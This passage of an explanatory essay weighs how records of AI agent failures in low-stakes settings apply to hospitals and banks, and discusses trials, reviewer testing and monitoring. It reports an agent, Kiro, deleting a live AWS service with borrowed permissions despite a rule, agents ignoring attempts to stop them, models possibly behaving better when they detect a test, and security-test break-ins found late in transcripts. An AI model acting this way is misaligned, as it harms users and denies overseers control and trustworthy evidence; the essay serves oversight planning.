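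The consequences differed more than the behavior. People who relied on the AWS service lost it without ever having dealt with Kiro, and the founder learned of the deletion only after it was complete. Wang and colleagues argue that what people can see, stop and undo depends heavily on how an operator sets up the agent, so the same model on the same task can fail in different ways. If Kiro had only been able to open a pull request, the same attempted fix might have ended as a rejected change in a dataset like AIDev.

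A volunteer project's rejection count doesn't distinguish dangerous changes from clumsy but harmless ones. A hospital or bank would learn more by reading the rejected changes and working out what each would have done if the agent had been able to make it directly.

### What carries over?

Failure rates carry over between similar tasks much better than between whole organizations. If a hospital used the same version of a food bank's agent to send shift reminders, with the same permissions and similar instructions, the food bank's failure rate on its own shift reminders would be a reasonable first estimate. The hospital should still check a sample, given how much the rates in Zhang's two groups differed.

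The hospital would need its own measurements of how well the agent chooses drug doses. It could have the agent recommend doses without administering them while doctors decided independently, and then have specialists examine every disagreement. This trial would be much safer than live use and would test the agent on the relevant tasks. But it would miss some problems that appear only when staff begin to rely on the agent, and a model that recognized the trial as a test might behave better than usual.

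Agents tend to fail in the same ways whether the stakes are low or high. They have made unauthorized changes, invented facts and ignored attempts to stop them in both kinds of setting. Wang and colleagues' 12 failure modes would therefore make a useful checklist for a bank, although the bank couldn't use the counts to predict which failure would be most common. But an agent's record on a project with no two-person approval rule can't show whether the agent would bypass one.

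Some oversight methods carry over to high-stakes work in their general form. A hospital could borrow the main features of Wikipedia's bot approval by requiring a named operator and approving one narrow task at a time. It would have to enforce those limits by restricting the agent's access, because a rule alone didn't stop Kiro when its borrowed permissions allowed it to break that rule.

A method has to be tested again in each place it is used. A hospital could test its reviewers by mixing known errors into an agent's recommendations during a trial and counting how many the reviewers catch, including late in a long shift. AI monitors also need regular retesting, because many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

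Keeping full logs isn't enough either. After the security tests, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four break-ins. In August, while assembling material to share with METR, it found the fourth among transcripts its first search had missed.
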